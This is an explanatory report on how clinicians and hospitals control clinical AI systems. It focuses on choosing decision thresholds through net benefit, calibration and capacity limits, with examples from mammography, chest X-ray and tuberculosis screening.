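# Human control of clinical AI: which decisions and settings clinicians should keep

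## What can a clinician or hospital control in a clinical AI system?

Clinical AI systems turn patient data into something a health worker can act on, such as a risk score, an alert, a marked area on a scan or a draft reply to a patient. Radiologists use them to look for tumours and collapsed lungs, screening programmes use them to sort mammograms, and hospital wards use them to spot patients who are getting worse. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into predictive AI, which estimates the risk of an event, and generative AI, which extracts, summarises and communicates information.

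People control these systems in two ways. A clinician can accept or reject the output for one patient. Someone also decides for all patients, often months beforehand, what the system looks for, how high a score must be to trigger an alert, and who gets the alert.

### One case, from image to action

Consider a mammogram from the breast screening programme of the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI product over 22,673 of the programme's examinations after the fact. In live use, the path of such a mammogram would look roughly like this:

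1. The images go from the mammography machine to the model. The programme decides which women and which machines to include. (One St. Gallen site had a machine that did not work with the product until September 2023.)
2. The model gives the case a score, a number that is higher when the model finds the condition more likely. This product's scores run from 0 to 100. As a rule, only the manufacturer can change how the model arrives at them.
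3. The software compares the score with the decision threshold, the score at or above which it flags a case. Depending on the product, the manufacturer, the hospital or the individual user sets that number.
4. The flag reaches somebody, perhaps as a mark on the image or a higher place in the reading queue. The hospital has a say in who sees it and when.
5. A clinician looks at the case and accepts the output, departs from it (an override), or asks for more tests first.

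Suppose the model gives a mammogram a score of 30. Blum and colleagues found that the best single threshold for all the programme's machines was 23, while the best for the Siemens machines alone was 37. The same mammogram would be flagged at the first threshold but not at the second. In the simulation, a flag led straight to a recall for further tests, but the researchers say a real programme would have to include radiologists for ethical and legal reasons.

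### What moving the threshold does

Thresholds are hard to set because some healthy people score higher than some sick people. *ROC Tutorial* (Gallas, 2022), a set of teaching slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), shows the scores as two overlapping humps, one for patients without cancer and one for patients with it. The threshold is a vertical line through the picture, and the system flags everyone to the right of it. If the line falls anywhere in the overlap, the system misses some patients with cancer and flags some without it. Moving the line to reduce one of these errors increases the other.

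Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. In a given population, each threshold produces one pair of these values, called an operating point. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) measures how well the model separates sick people from healthy people across all thresholds. According to the University of Florida's *Understanding Key Classification Metrics* (2026), a value close to 1 is excellent and a value near 0.5 is no better than chance. Because the AUC covers every threshold, a hospital that knows only a product's AUC cannot tell how many cases the product will miss or how many alerts it will raise.

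An invented example makes the trade concrete. Of 10,000 patients, 200 have a disease. The hospital runs one model at either of two thresholds.

| | Setting A (lower threshold) | Setting B (higher threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Sick patients found | 190 | 160 |
| Sick patients missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 490 |
| All patients flagged | 2,150 | 650 |
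| Alert rate | 21.5% | 6.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 8.8% | 24.6% |

In setting A, the system flags 20% of the 9,800 people without the disease, and these are the false alarms. The alert rate is the share of all cases that the system flags. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is 190 out of 2,150 (about one in eleven) in setting A and 160 out of 650 (about one in four) in setting B. Switching from A to B avoids 1,470 false alarms but leaves 30 more sick people unflagged, which is 49 false alarms avoided for each additional miss. People can use a formula to weigh false alarms against misses, but they have to choose the weights themselves.

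Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients had it, setting A would find 95 of them and raise 1,980 false alarms. The predictive value would drop to 4.6%, even though sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A setting that clinicians find tolerable in a specialist clinic can therefore produce more false alarms than a screening programme can handle.

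A score can be read as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the FDA's glossary of AI terms explains that if a well-calibrated model predicts a 20% chance of breast cancer, about 20 of every 100 patients with that prediction have the disease. The St. Gallen scores can't be read as probabilities. Of the mammograms that scored 23 or more, only about 2.6% belonged to women with a cancer that the programme found at screening or that was discovered within a year.

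A threshold also does not fix the operating point by itself. In St. Gallen, the threshold of 23 flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. Sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens images and 65.7% on the Philips images. Differences between the patients are unlikely to explain this, since the programme's radiologists had found cancer at similar rates in both groups (5.3 and 5.7 per 1,000). The Philips group included only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%. The difference in alert rates is much more certain because it is based on thousands of images.

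Some manufacturers let users choose a performance level, which is a preset operating point with a name such as "high sensitivity" instead of a number. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026) compared two such presets of one research model on the chest X-rays of 375 patients. For nodules, masses and similar opacities in the lung, the threshold was 0.10 in the high-sensitivity mode and 0.35 in the high-specificity mode. On its own, the model reached 97.1% sensitivity and 39.0% specificity in the high-sensitivity mode, compared with 92.8% and 54.7% in the high-specificity mode.

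Six radiologists also read the X-rays using each preset. Their sensitivity hardly differed (92.0% and 91.1%), while their specificity was 52.3% with the high-sensitivity preset and 57.3% with the other. The preset may therefore affect doctors' own conclusions, but I would not put much weight on the size of that effect.

 The same radiologists, reading without any AI, had already scored 54.8% in one session and 59.1% in the other.

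### Case-level decisions and configuration decisions

In a case-level decision, a clinician accepts the system's output for one patient, overrides it, or orders another test before deciding. Clinicians have context that the model lacks. In *It depends*, Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tried out a chest X-ray prototype with 13 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya. On one image, the prototype had correctly marked three findings, including a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, which can be fatal). The radiologist thought the case might not be urgent because the pneumothorax was smaller than before, which suggested that the patient was already being treated.

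A configuration decision concerns how the system behaves for many patients. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance document, recommends that manufacturers describe every element a user can configure, who makes the choice, and whether it applies to one patient, one clinical site or a whole hospital network. Across the literature the main controls are these:

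- The patients, wards, machines and data that feed the system.
- The findings it reports. A chest X-ray product may detect over a hundred, and a hospital may want only some of them.
- The threshold, either one for everything or one per finding. A Danish radiologist in the study by Zając and colleagues wanted a low threshold for pneumothorax, so as to find every case, and a higher one for fibrosis, which is less critical.
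- Who gets the alert, and what comes with it, for instance a heat map or a box around the suspicious area.
- The escalation criteria, which determine when a case goes to a human. They matter most in systems that act first, such as a program that phones patients.
- For generative systems, the prompt, the information sources and the range of permitted tasks. Such a system often has no single score for a hospital to put a threshold on.
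- Whether the system runs at all. A hospital can pause it, narrow its use or retire it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, found repeated calls for rules on retiring models but little direct evidence of how organisations do it.

Not every product offers all of these. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* used the manufacturers' default thresholds to compare two vendors' tools because scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both. Clinicians may also not know how to use the controls they have. The radiologists who worked with the Danish-Kenyan prototype could adjust its thresholds but found the numbers arbitrary, even after the designers added an estimate of false positives. "You don't have any idea what the effect is," one said. Another wanted to test settings on real cases and count what the system missed.

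Greater Manchester did something similar, with a list of findings instead of a threshold. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) studied a product used there that can detect 124 findings. Its triage function prioritises an X-ray for reading if it detects any finding on a list that each hospital must draw up beforehand. The team modelled three lists for lung cancer on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors. A list of 18 findings prioritised 10.8% of the X-rays, a list of 32 prioritised 21.6%, and a list of 41 prioritised 37.9%. In a separate group of 1,282 patients with known lung cancer, the same lists would have prioritised 90.8%, 95.9% and 97.3%. That group included only cancers for which the original radiologist had reported an abnormality, so the share of all lung cancers would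 be lower.

Choosing the longest list instead of the shortest changes how soon a radiologist would read 3,744 X-rays in about two months. In the 10,000-patient example, moving from setting A to setting B changes what happens to 1,500 people, while a clinician's override changes what happens to one.

Clinicians can override only the outputs they see. If they see only flagged cases, they never get to decide about the 40 sick patients whom setting B misses. Where clinicians read every case, as in the Manchester triage scheme, a missing flag causes delay but not necessarily a missed diagnosis. A poor setting also repeats its error. In St. Gallen, 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on images from Philips machines scored below the general threshold of 23.

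### How people supervise a running system

Writers on AI oversight classify arrangements by when a person steps in. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each output before it takes effect. For example, a deterioration alert goes to a clinician, who decides whether to examine the patient. With a human on the loop, the system acts first and a person supervises and can intervene. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of a model that starts outreach to patients by a fixed protocol, while staff check flagged or sampled cases afterwards. This arrangement depends on staff finding errors in time to correct them. Poursoltan and colleagues add an automated arrangement, in which the system does the task at scale and escalates only cases that meet established criteria. They do not treat automation as the goal, and they expect many applications to keep a human in the loop permanently.

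Terms for human control vary between sources. In the FDA's glossary, "human in the loop" means people interacting with a machine-learning model to improve it over time, rather than reviewing its output for a patient. European ethics guidelines from 2019 add a third term, "human-in-command". *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, explains it as high-level supervision that includes deciding when and how to use the system, which is close to what this report calls configuration.

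A person in the loop does not guarantee control. According to the University of York's guidance on human control of AI, people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. Even then, they may accept a wrong output without enough scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias. Looking back over past cases gives even less control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) classes it as review because it leaves the outputs unchanged. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

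Much of that testing can happen in silent deployment, also called shadow mode. The system runs on real patients as they come in and logs its outputs, but clinicians do not see these outputs and care does not change. The hospital can then compare the outputs with what happened to the patients and count the alerts that a given threshold would have raised. The Manchester team chose its list of findings this way.

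Silent running can also expose a model that does not work. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper, describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants whose AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, the level of chance, on new patients. The team traced the failure to changes in the children's ages, which kidney was affected and the image format. After corrections, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. No threshold could have fixed the original version, because its scores carried no usable information about which infants were sick. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review by its researchers found huge variation in how teams conduct silent trials, and no clear guidelines for them.

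## How should a decision threshold be chosen?

A hospital that runs a system silently can count the alerts and missed cases at any threshold. It cannot choose the best threshold from these counts alone, because the choice also depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Decision theory provides a way to convert that comparison into a threshold.

### The treatment threshold

The usual method comes from two physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who introduced it in 1975. They considered a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease and must decide whether to treat. Let r be the probability that the patient has it. Treating a sick patient brings a benefit B compared with leaving the disease untreated, and treating a healthy patient does a harm H compared with leaving that patient alone. On average, then:

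expected gain from treating = r × B − (1 − r) × H

Treatment is worthwhile when the gain is positive, so when r × B is larger than (1 − r) × H. Rearranging gives the rule:

treat if r > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, p. It depends only on the ratio of H to B, so their units don't matter. The threshold is 50% if the benefit is as large as the harm, and 1% if the benefit is 99 times the harm.

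In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) calculate a threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who would die or become severely ill: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, 5 for unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour, and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. The benefit of treating a cancer (B) is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, the harm of unnecessary surgery (H) is 5, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. At that threshold, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%.

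With clinical AI, "treat" means whatever action a flag triggers, which is often another test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for doctors who can order a test. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the higher one. An unneeded scan usually does much less harm than unneeded surgery, so a flag that leads to a scan can have a lower threshold.

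B also has to be the benefit that patients actually get. *Threshold analysis* (2017) points out that the classic rule covers the risk of a wrong diagnosis but not the risk that treatment fails. If treatment in the ovarian example brought only half the assumed benefit, B would be 40 and the threshold would rise to 11%. When a bad outcome is part of the disease's definition, the classic formula counts it twice, and the corrected threshold is the same or lower, according to *The threshold model revisited*. This could happen with a model that predicts "deterioration" and counts death as deterioration.

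### Net benefit

The treatment threshold applies to one patient at a time. To compare two settings of a system, people need to add up the results for everybody. Net benefit does this by counting the true positives and subtracting the false positives, after scaling the false positives down to what they matter:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of patients. The factor p/(1 − p) equals H/B, the harm of one false positive divided by the benefit of one true positive. At p = 1%, the harm of a false positive is 1/99 of the benefit of a true positive, and at p = 5% it is 1/19.

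In the example of 10,000 patients, 200 of them sick, setting A found 190 of the sick patients and raised 1,960 false alarms, while setting B found 160 and raised 490. At p = 1%, the net benefit of A is 0.0190 − 0.1960/99 = 0.0170.

| Treatment threshold p | False alarms worth one found case | Setting A | Setting B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.0170 | 0.0155 | 0.0101 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 | 0.0000 |
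| 5% | 19 | 0.0087 | 0.0134 | −0.0316 |

When p is 1%, setting A has a higher net benefit than setting B by 0.0015 per patient, which is equivalent to finding 15 more sick people per 10,000 with no extra false alarms. When p is 5%, B has the higher net benefit, by the equivalent of 47 more sick people found per 10,000. The two settings are equal at 2% because moving from B to A adds 49 false alarms for each extra case found, and 1/(1 + 49) is 2%. A is better only if p is below 2%, which means that people would accept more than 49 false alarms to find one more case.

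A plot of net benefit against p is a decision curve. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes a basic check on any such curve, which is whether the model beats both acting on everyone and acting on no one. The invented example passes over a wide range. Flagging everyone is best only if p is below about 0.13%, setting A is best from there to 2%, and setting B is best from 2% to 24.6%. Above that, the hospital would do better to switch the system off. (The 24.6% is B's positive predictive value. A setting does more good than harm only while the share of its flags that are correct is higher than p.)

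Researchers often leave out decision curves. The review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* found that few studies of machine learning in heart surgery included them. In a large comparison that did, machine learning had a modest advantage over the established risk score.

### What Youden's index and the F-score assume

Many studies choose the threshold with a statistic that does not account for harms or benefits. The most common is Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the example, A scores 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75, and B scores 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. The index rates the two settings equally, even though A misses 10 sick people and B misses 40.

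The tie arises because Youden's index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. Among these patients, one point of sensitivity is 2 people and one point of specificity is 98 people. The index therefore counts one missed case as equal to 49 false alarms, the same rate at which A and B tied on net benefit. *Novel decision-theoretic and risk-stratification metrics of predictive performance* (2017) shows that when p equals the prevalence (the share of people with the disease), net benefit equals Youden's index times the prevalence, which here is 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.0150. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that choosing a threshold by Youden's index implies a treatment threshold equal to the prevalence.

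There is no medical reason for that rate. If the disease were half as common, the rate would rise from 49 to 99 false alarms per case, even though the disease would be no worse for those who have it. In the ADNEX data, where malignancy was common (41%), the index would instead allow only about 1.4 false alarms per cancer, compared with the 16 that Wynants and colleagues derived from the harms.

The F-score, or F1, is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity. It is much higher for B, at 0.38 compared with 0.16. Starting from B, flagging more people raises the F-score only if more than about 19% of the additional people are sick, which means at most roughly four false alarms per additional case. This limit has no clinical basis either, and it also changes with prevalence, as the formula in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*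 (2021) shows.

Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, does worst. Flagging nobody in the example is 98% accurate.

Youden's index can be useful when nobody acts on individual cases, unlike in a hospital deciding which patients to call back. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends using it to set the threshold for language models that grade other models' outputs, when the aim is to estimate how often a fault occurs. The higher the index, the more fully the estimates reflect true differences in frequency.

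### Why the score has to be calibrated

H/(H + B) is a probability, so a hospital can use it as the system's decision threshold only if the system's scores are also probabilities. The derivation in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) assumes that the scores are calibrated and therefore sets the probability of disease among people who score exactly t equal to t.

Suppose a model for ovarian cancer reports twice the true risk, so a woman with a score of 6% has a real risk of 3%. If surgeons operate at a score of 6%, they will perform about 32 unnecessary operations for each cancer among women near the threshold, instead of the 16 they meant to accept. The model may still rank patients well, so the error would not show up in its AUC.

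Many imaging products give scores that are not probabilities, like the 0-to-100 scores in St. Gallen. Net benefit still works for them because it needs only counts. The hospital first agrees on p. It then runs the system on local cases with known outcomes, calculates the net benefit at each possible score threshold, and chooses the threshold where it is highest. The result is less reliable when the sample includes few sick people. Wynants and colleagues warn that the best threshold in one small dataset may not be the best in the next.

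### Three myths about thresholds

Wynants and colleagues use the ovarian example to argue against three beliefs they regard as myths.

Sorting patients into "high risk" and "low risk" groups discards information. A woman with a 30% risk of cancer may want different care from a woman with a 2% risk, even if both fall below the threshold. A risk estimate also lets patients apply their own threshold. Wynants and colleagues therefore generally prefer estimates to groups, but they accept that groups help where staff have to act fast, as in emergency medicine. Most AI alerts are such cases, since the software has to either interrupt somebody or not.

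A statistician cannot calculate the best threshold from the data alone, because it also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For ADNEX, the threshold that minimises the number of wrong classifications is 31%. Applying the published figures to 1,000 patients gives about 49 missed cancers and 89 false alarms at 31%, compared with 8 missed cancers and 230 false alarms at 6%. The higher threshold produces 100 fewer errors in total, but it misses 41 more cancers while avoiding 141 false alarms. It is therefore better only if a missed cancer is less than about 3.4 times as bad as an unneeded operation.

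A decision threshold is separate from the model, so clinicians can use one risk score with several thresholds. US guidelines on statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) are an example. In 2013 two American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended treatment, and a federal task force later recommended a higher threshold. Wynants and colleagues conclude that a model has no single sensitivity and that developers should report results at several thresholds. A hospital can use those results to decide whether to buy a product, but if the product's threshold is locked, the hospital can't use them to choose a different one.

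The argument is sound, but the 6% is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Wynants and colleagues note that reliable data on harms and benefits are rarely available and may not apply in another place or time. They suggest that a very cautious person might go as low as 1%. The formula therefore narrows the choice but still leaves a range, from accepting 16 false alarms per cancer at 6% to accepting 99 at 1%.

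### When the service cannot follow up every flag

In the examples so far, somebody follows up every flag. Suppose instead the hospital in the 10,000-patient example can follow up only 1,000 flags.

| Policy | Patients followed up | Sick patients found | Unused places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A, 1,000 of the 2,150 flags picked at random | 1,000 | about 88 | 0 |
| Setting B | 650 | 160 | 350 |
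| The 1,000 highest scores | 1,000 | between 167 and 190 | 0 |

Setting A now finds barely half as many sick people as setting B, because false alarms take up the places. "At random" may sound unfair to A, but it is roughly what happens when staff work through a list in order of arrival. If they work through it in order of score instead, A turns into the policy in the bottom row. (The range there assumes that risk rises with the score.)

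Singh, Shah and Vickers give formulas for this situation in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* and call the result the realized net benefit. At p = 1%, a random pick from A's flags has a realized net benefit of 0.0079, down from 0.0170 without the limit. B stays at 0.0155. In one of their case studies, a hypothetical model for intensive care admission loses much of its value when only three beds are free.

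It is sometimes better to leave places empty. At p = 5%, the 350 places that B leaves empty are worth filling only if at least 18 of the extra patients are sick. Otherwise the false alarms do more harm than finding the extra cases does good, and the staff's time is better spent on other work.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for people who reach the service without a flag. In its example, 100 people compete for 20 places. Each person has a 10% chance of requesting a place without a flag and a 60% chance with one, and the service picks among the requests at random. Flagging the 10% at highest risk produces 15 requests and leaves five places unused. Flagging the top 20% produces exactly 20 requests. Flagging about 30% is best, however, because the extra requests from high-risk people displace some from low-risk people who came without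 a flag. From 40% upwards, the flagged people are themselves too low-risk for this to help.

Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold in this model is always the lower of the one that just fills the places and the one that gives the highest average value per place. If flags are the only way in, the service should fill its places with the highest scores. Judging by their figures, this simpler policy is often nearly as good. Flagging 20% reaches an expected 14.0 people in need, and flagging 30% reaches 14.2.

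Ignoring capacity altogether leads to far larger losses. Chan and colleagues simulated a sepsis warning system using patient data from eight New York hospitals. One physician assistant covered 200 patients and could check between 10 and 100 of them per shift. With fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients regardless of staffing, the assistant reached up to 40% fewer sepsis cases than with the best threshold. When the assistant could check no more than 30 patients, a model with an AUC of 0.806 outperformed one with an AUC of 0.826 by up to 22.8%. These results are simulated, and the probabilities that the assistant would check a patient came from consulting a clinician, not from measurement. The simulation also assumes that a false positive does no harm beyond using up one of the assistant's limited checks, which is reasonable for a chart review but not for a biopsy.

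The number of assessments a service can carry out can determine the threshold. The Japanese study *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* considers a municipal check-up of 800 older people, roughly 230 of whom have mild cognitive impairment. The threshold chosen by Youden's index would send about 310 people for a 20-minute assessment, finding 137 cases and missing 90. A threshold with 90% sensitivity would send about 600, finding 203 and missing 24. Most of the municipalities can manage 300 to 350 assessments, so only the first threshold is feasible for them. The study describes the missed cases as a result of limited capacity, acceptable only if the programme is repeated every year.

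The lower threshold would find 66 more cases, but it would also produce 224 more false alarms, or 3.4 per additional case, and take about 97 more hours of staff time. Anyone who thinks finding a case is worth four unneeded assessments should prefer the lower threshold. The obstacle is a staffing budget, which somebody could decide to change.

### A threshold for switching a feature on

The same fraction can guide decisions about whole systems. In *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, Mikkelsen (2026) applied it to software that searches patient records for passages relevant to a clinician's question. Such software represents each text as a list of numbers. A mathematical correction called whitening can adjust those numbers without retraining the model, and it takes little computation. Whitening improves the search in some installations and worsens it in others.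 Mikkelsen asked how likely whitening must be to help before a health system should apply it everywhere.

He took results for 13 configurations of such software and measured how high the first relevant document came in the search results, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction helped six configurations, by 0.0757 on average, and harmed seven, by 0.0766. The formula has the same form as Pauker and Kassirer's, with installations in place of patients:

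p* = harm / (benefit + harm) = 0.0766 / (0.0757 + 0.0766) = 0.50

Universal use therefore makes sense only if more than half of the installations would benefit. That is unknown, because nobody had tested the correction on any of the 55 published systems that Mikkelsen reviewed. He recommends that each site test it on its own documents first. A test under a single set of conditions would be worth running if the site's prior chance of benefit were at least 21%, and a test under six sets would be worth running if it were at least 7%. Small samples make the test unreliable. With 10 documents, the correction passed in about two thirds of the runs where it did harm, compared with under 3% with 75 documents.

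The figure of 0.50 depends heavily on its assumptions:

- It treats a given loss in search quality as exactly as important as an equal gain. If a gain matters four times as much as a loss, the threshold falls to 0.20, and if it matters a quarter as much, the threshold rises to 0.80. Mikkelsen had no clinical evidence on which is right.
- It depends on a technical setting of the correction. Across six values of that setting, the threshold ranged from 0.32 to 0.70.
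- It comes from a hand-picked set of configurations, sorted into "helped" and "harmed" by the same results that supply the averages. Mikkelsen therefore gives no confidence interval. Moving the line between the groups shifts the threshold between 0.35 and 0.58.
- It ignores the cost of the correction, which he put at €1,468 over five years against €344 million of affected value. Some inputs to the larger figure are only illustrative, but it would have to be wrong by orders of magnitude to matter.

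Thresholds derived from notes at two US hospitals ranged from 0.27 to 0.85, depending on the hospital, the query style and the text length. None of this work used patient outcomes. The case for local testing is much stronger than the case for a threshold of 0.50, because the correction improved the same model's performance on short extracts but worsened it on whole notes.

### The exchange rate between misses and false alarms

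All these methods need someone to state how many false alarms one found case is worth, and the threshold can then be calculated. Van Calster and colleagues hold that the arguments for a threshold should be medical, not statistical. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) notes that you can also work backwards from a threshold to learn something about the values behind it. A hospital that runs setting B when it could have run setting A is acting as if a found case were worth fewer than 49 false alarms, whether or not anyone there has thought about it.

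*Learning Decision Thresholds for Risk-Stratification Models from Aggregate Clinician Behavior* (Patel, Steinberg and colleagues, 2021) infers from records of statin prescriptions the level of risk at which doctors start treatment. A hospital can compare a proposed threshold with such a figure, and a large gap would be a reason to investigate. But the figure describes what doctors do, including any habits of over- or undertreatment, so it can't show that they weigh the harms of one against the other well.

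Few people can readily say how many false alarms they would accept, so Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the highest and lowest number that seems reasonable. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* instead describes a programme that shows clinical teams the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds before they choose. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* fixed two thresholds in advance for a model that predicts which HIV patients have treatment that is not working. One was for programmes that want to find at least 95% of these patients, and the other, set at the 95th percentile of predicted risk, was for programmes short of capacity.

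A single exchange rate between false alarms and missed cancers is also a simplification. A false alarm may lead to a second look at an image or to a needle biopsy of the lung, and a missed cancer may grow slowly or kill within a year. If these harms differ a lot between the findings a system reports, each finding needs its own rate.

The rate does not have to be precise, because people only need to know whether it is above or below 49 to choose between A and B. If everyone's range runs from 10 to 30 false alarms per case, B is the right setting, and if it runs from 60 to 200, A is. If some people say 20 and others say 100, measuring the model's sensitivity more exactly will not resolve the disagreement, and the hospital has to decide whose answer to use.

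## What happens when hospitals and screening programmes set their own thresholds for imaging AI?

A hospital that sets its own threshold can easily count the alerts from stored scores. Counting misses takes much more work, because someone has to find out which patients were sick, including those the system did not flag. Teams working on chest X-rays, tuberculosis and mammograms have handled this problem differently, and some of their results are much better supported than others.

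### Chest X-rays: one hospital, two groups of patients

Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, combined two sets of images to avoid labelling thousands of X-rays. The first contained 563 emergency department X-rays, chosen to include many examples of four findings: pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), consolidation that suggests pneumonia, pneumothorax, and nodules. Six radiologists and trainees had judged every image, so the team could measure the AI's sensitivity at each threshold. The second set contained all 15,786 upright chest X-rays that a Munich university hospital took in 2018. Most had no expert labels, but the team could still use them to measure the alert rate at each threshold, separately for inpatients and outpatients.

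The team then lowered the threshold for each finding until gaining another percentage point of sensitivity raised the alert rate by more than one percentage point. To test the new thresholds, one radiologist read 200 inpatient and 200 outpatient X-rays from the routine set. The table compares this pre-commercial system's default thresholds with the local ones.

| Finding and patients | Threshold | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Alert rate |
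|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, outpatients | 0.145 → 0.009 | 46.8% → 87.2% | 86.0% → 73.5% | 10.6% → 44.0% |
| Effusion, inpatients | 0.145 → 0.033 | 76.3% → 93.5% | 83.0% → 79.0% | 40.6% → 59.1% |
| Consolidation, outpatients | 0.185 → 0.044 | 53.2% → 97.9% | 79.0% → 45.5% | 18.2% → 69.9% |
| Consolidation, inpatients | 0.185 → 0.090 | 58.6% → 82.8% | 77.5% → 65.5% | 33.8% → 56.8% |
| Pneumothorax, outpatients | 0.208 → 0.079 | 80.0% → 80.0% | 96.0% → 74.5% | 4.6% → 20.4% |
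| Pneumothorax, inpatients | 0.208 → 0.191 | 76.0% → 76.0% | 88.5% → 88.0% | 12.4% → 13.9% |
| Nodules, outpatients | 0.089 → 0.022 | 81.3% → 93.8% | 78.0% → 37.5% | 26.9% → 65.4% |
| Nodules, inpatients | 0.089 → 0.186 | 90.9% → 90.9% | 69.5% → 82.5% | 38.7% → 22.0% |

In the first row, 47 of the 200 outpatients had an effusion. At the default threshold, the AI found 22 of them with 3 false alarms. At the lower local threshold, it found 41 with 47 false alarms, or about 2.3 more false alarms for each additional effusion found. Accuracy fell because missed effusions and false alarms count equally in its calculation. The lower threshold is the better choice for anyone willing to accept three false alarms to find one more effusion.

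The default threshold was too low for nodules in inpatients. Raising it cut false alarms from 60 to 34 without losing any of the nodules the system had found. In outpatients, the same rule called for a lower threshold, which produced alerts on almost two thirds of X-rays, a rate few radiologists would tolerate.

Rudolph and colleagues treat their rule as the upper limit of what anyone could justify, and they do not recommend running the system at these settings. At the stopping point, flagging a further 1% of all patients finds a further 1% of the sick ones, the same as picking patients at random.

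The rule is also similar to Youden's index. If sensitivity is the same in both sets of images, the rule stops at the threshold where sensitivity plus specificity is highest among the hospital's routine patients. It therefore shares the index's weakness, which is that the exchange rate between false alarms and detected cases depends on how common the finding is. Among outpatients, 23.5% had an effusion and 2.5% had a pneumothorax, so the rule would accept about 3 false alarms to find the last effusion and about 39 to find the last pneumothorax. A hospital that has agreed on its own exchange rate can use the same two sets of images and stop earlier.

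The results come from one hospital and one product, and a single expert supplied the reference answers for the 400 test cases. Only five of the outpatients had a pneumothorax, so the test could not show whether the extra alerts would have found more pneumothoraces. The study used stored images, so it did not observe how radiologists would react to the alerts. However, apart from six shared X-rays, the data used to set the thresholds were separate from the test cases, so the figures in the table come from a fair test of the thresholds.

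### Tuberculosis: a threshold for every programme

Tuberculosis programmes use software to read chest X-rays where radiologists are scarce. The software scores each X-ray, and people who score at or above the threshold are sent for a sputum test, usually a molecular test such as Xpert. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. Many products come without a preset threshold, and in the evidence WHO reviewed, the same product at the same threshold performed very differently from one setting to another.

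WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) describes how a programme can run its own study:

1. Define the setting. In community screening, usually fewer than 5% of people have tuberculosis, and often in a mild form. Among people who come to a clinic with symptoms, 10–20% have it.
2. Choose a design. The programme can enrol everybody who is eligible, or take known cases and non-cases from its records. Using records is cheaper, but the people in them may differ from those the programme will screen.
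3. Give everyone an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever the score. Otherwise the study learns nothing about cases below the threshold.
4. Continue until there are enough cases. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points takes 138 people with tuberculosis, and a sensitivity of about 80% takes 246.
5. Load the scores and test results into an online tool, which shows the missed cases, unneeded tests and costs at each threshold.
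6. Pick the threshold that fits the programme's goals and budget.

WHO also advises programmes to keep comparing the software with human readers and laboratory results afterwards.

Step 4 is the hardest because it requires testing so many people. Finding 138 cases of tuberculosis means testing 6,900 people if 2% have the disease, or 27,600 if 0.5% do. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, lists three strategies that are less demanding than the full study. The least demanding is "set and forget", and the other two adjust the threshold as results come in.

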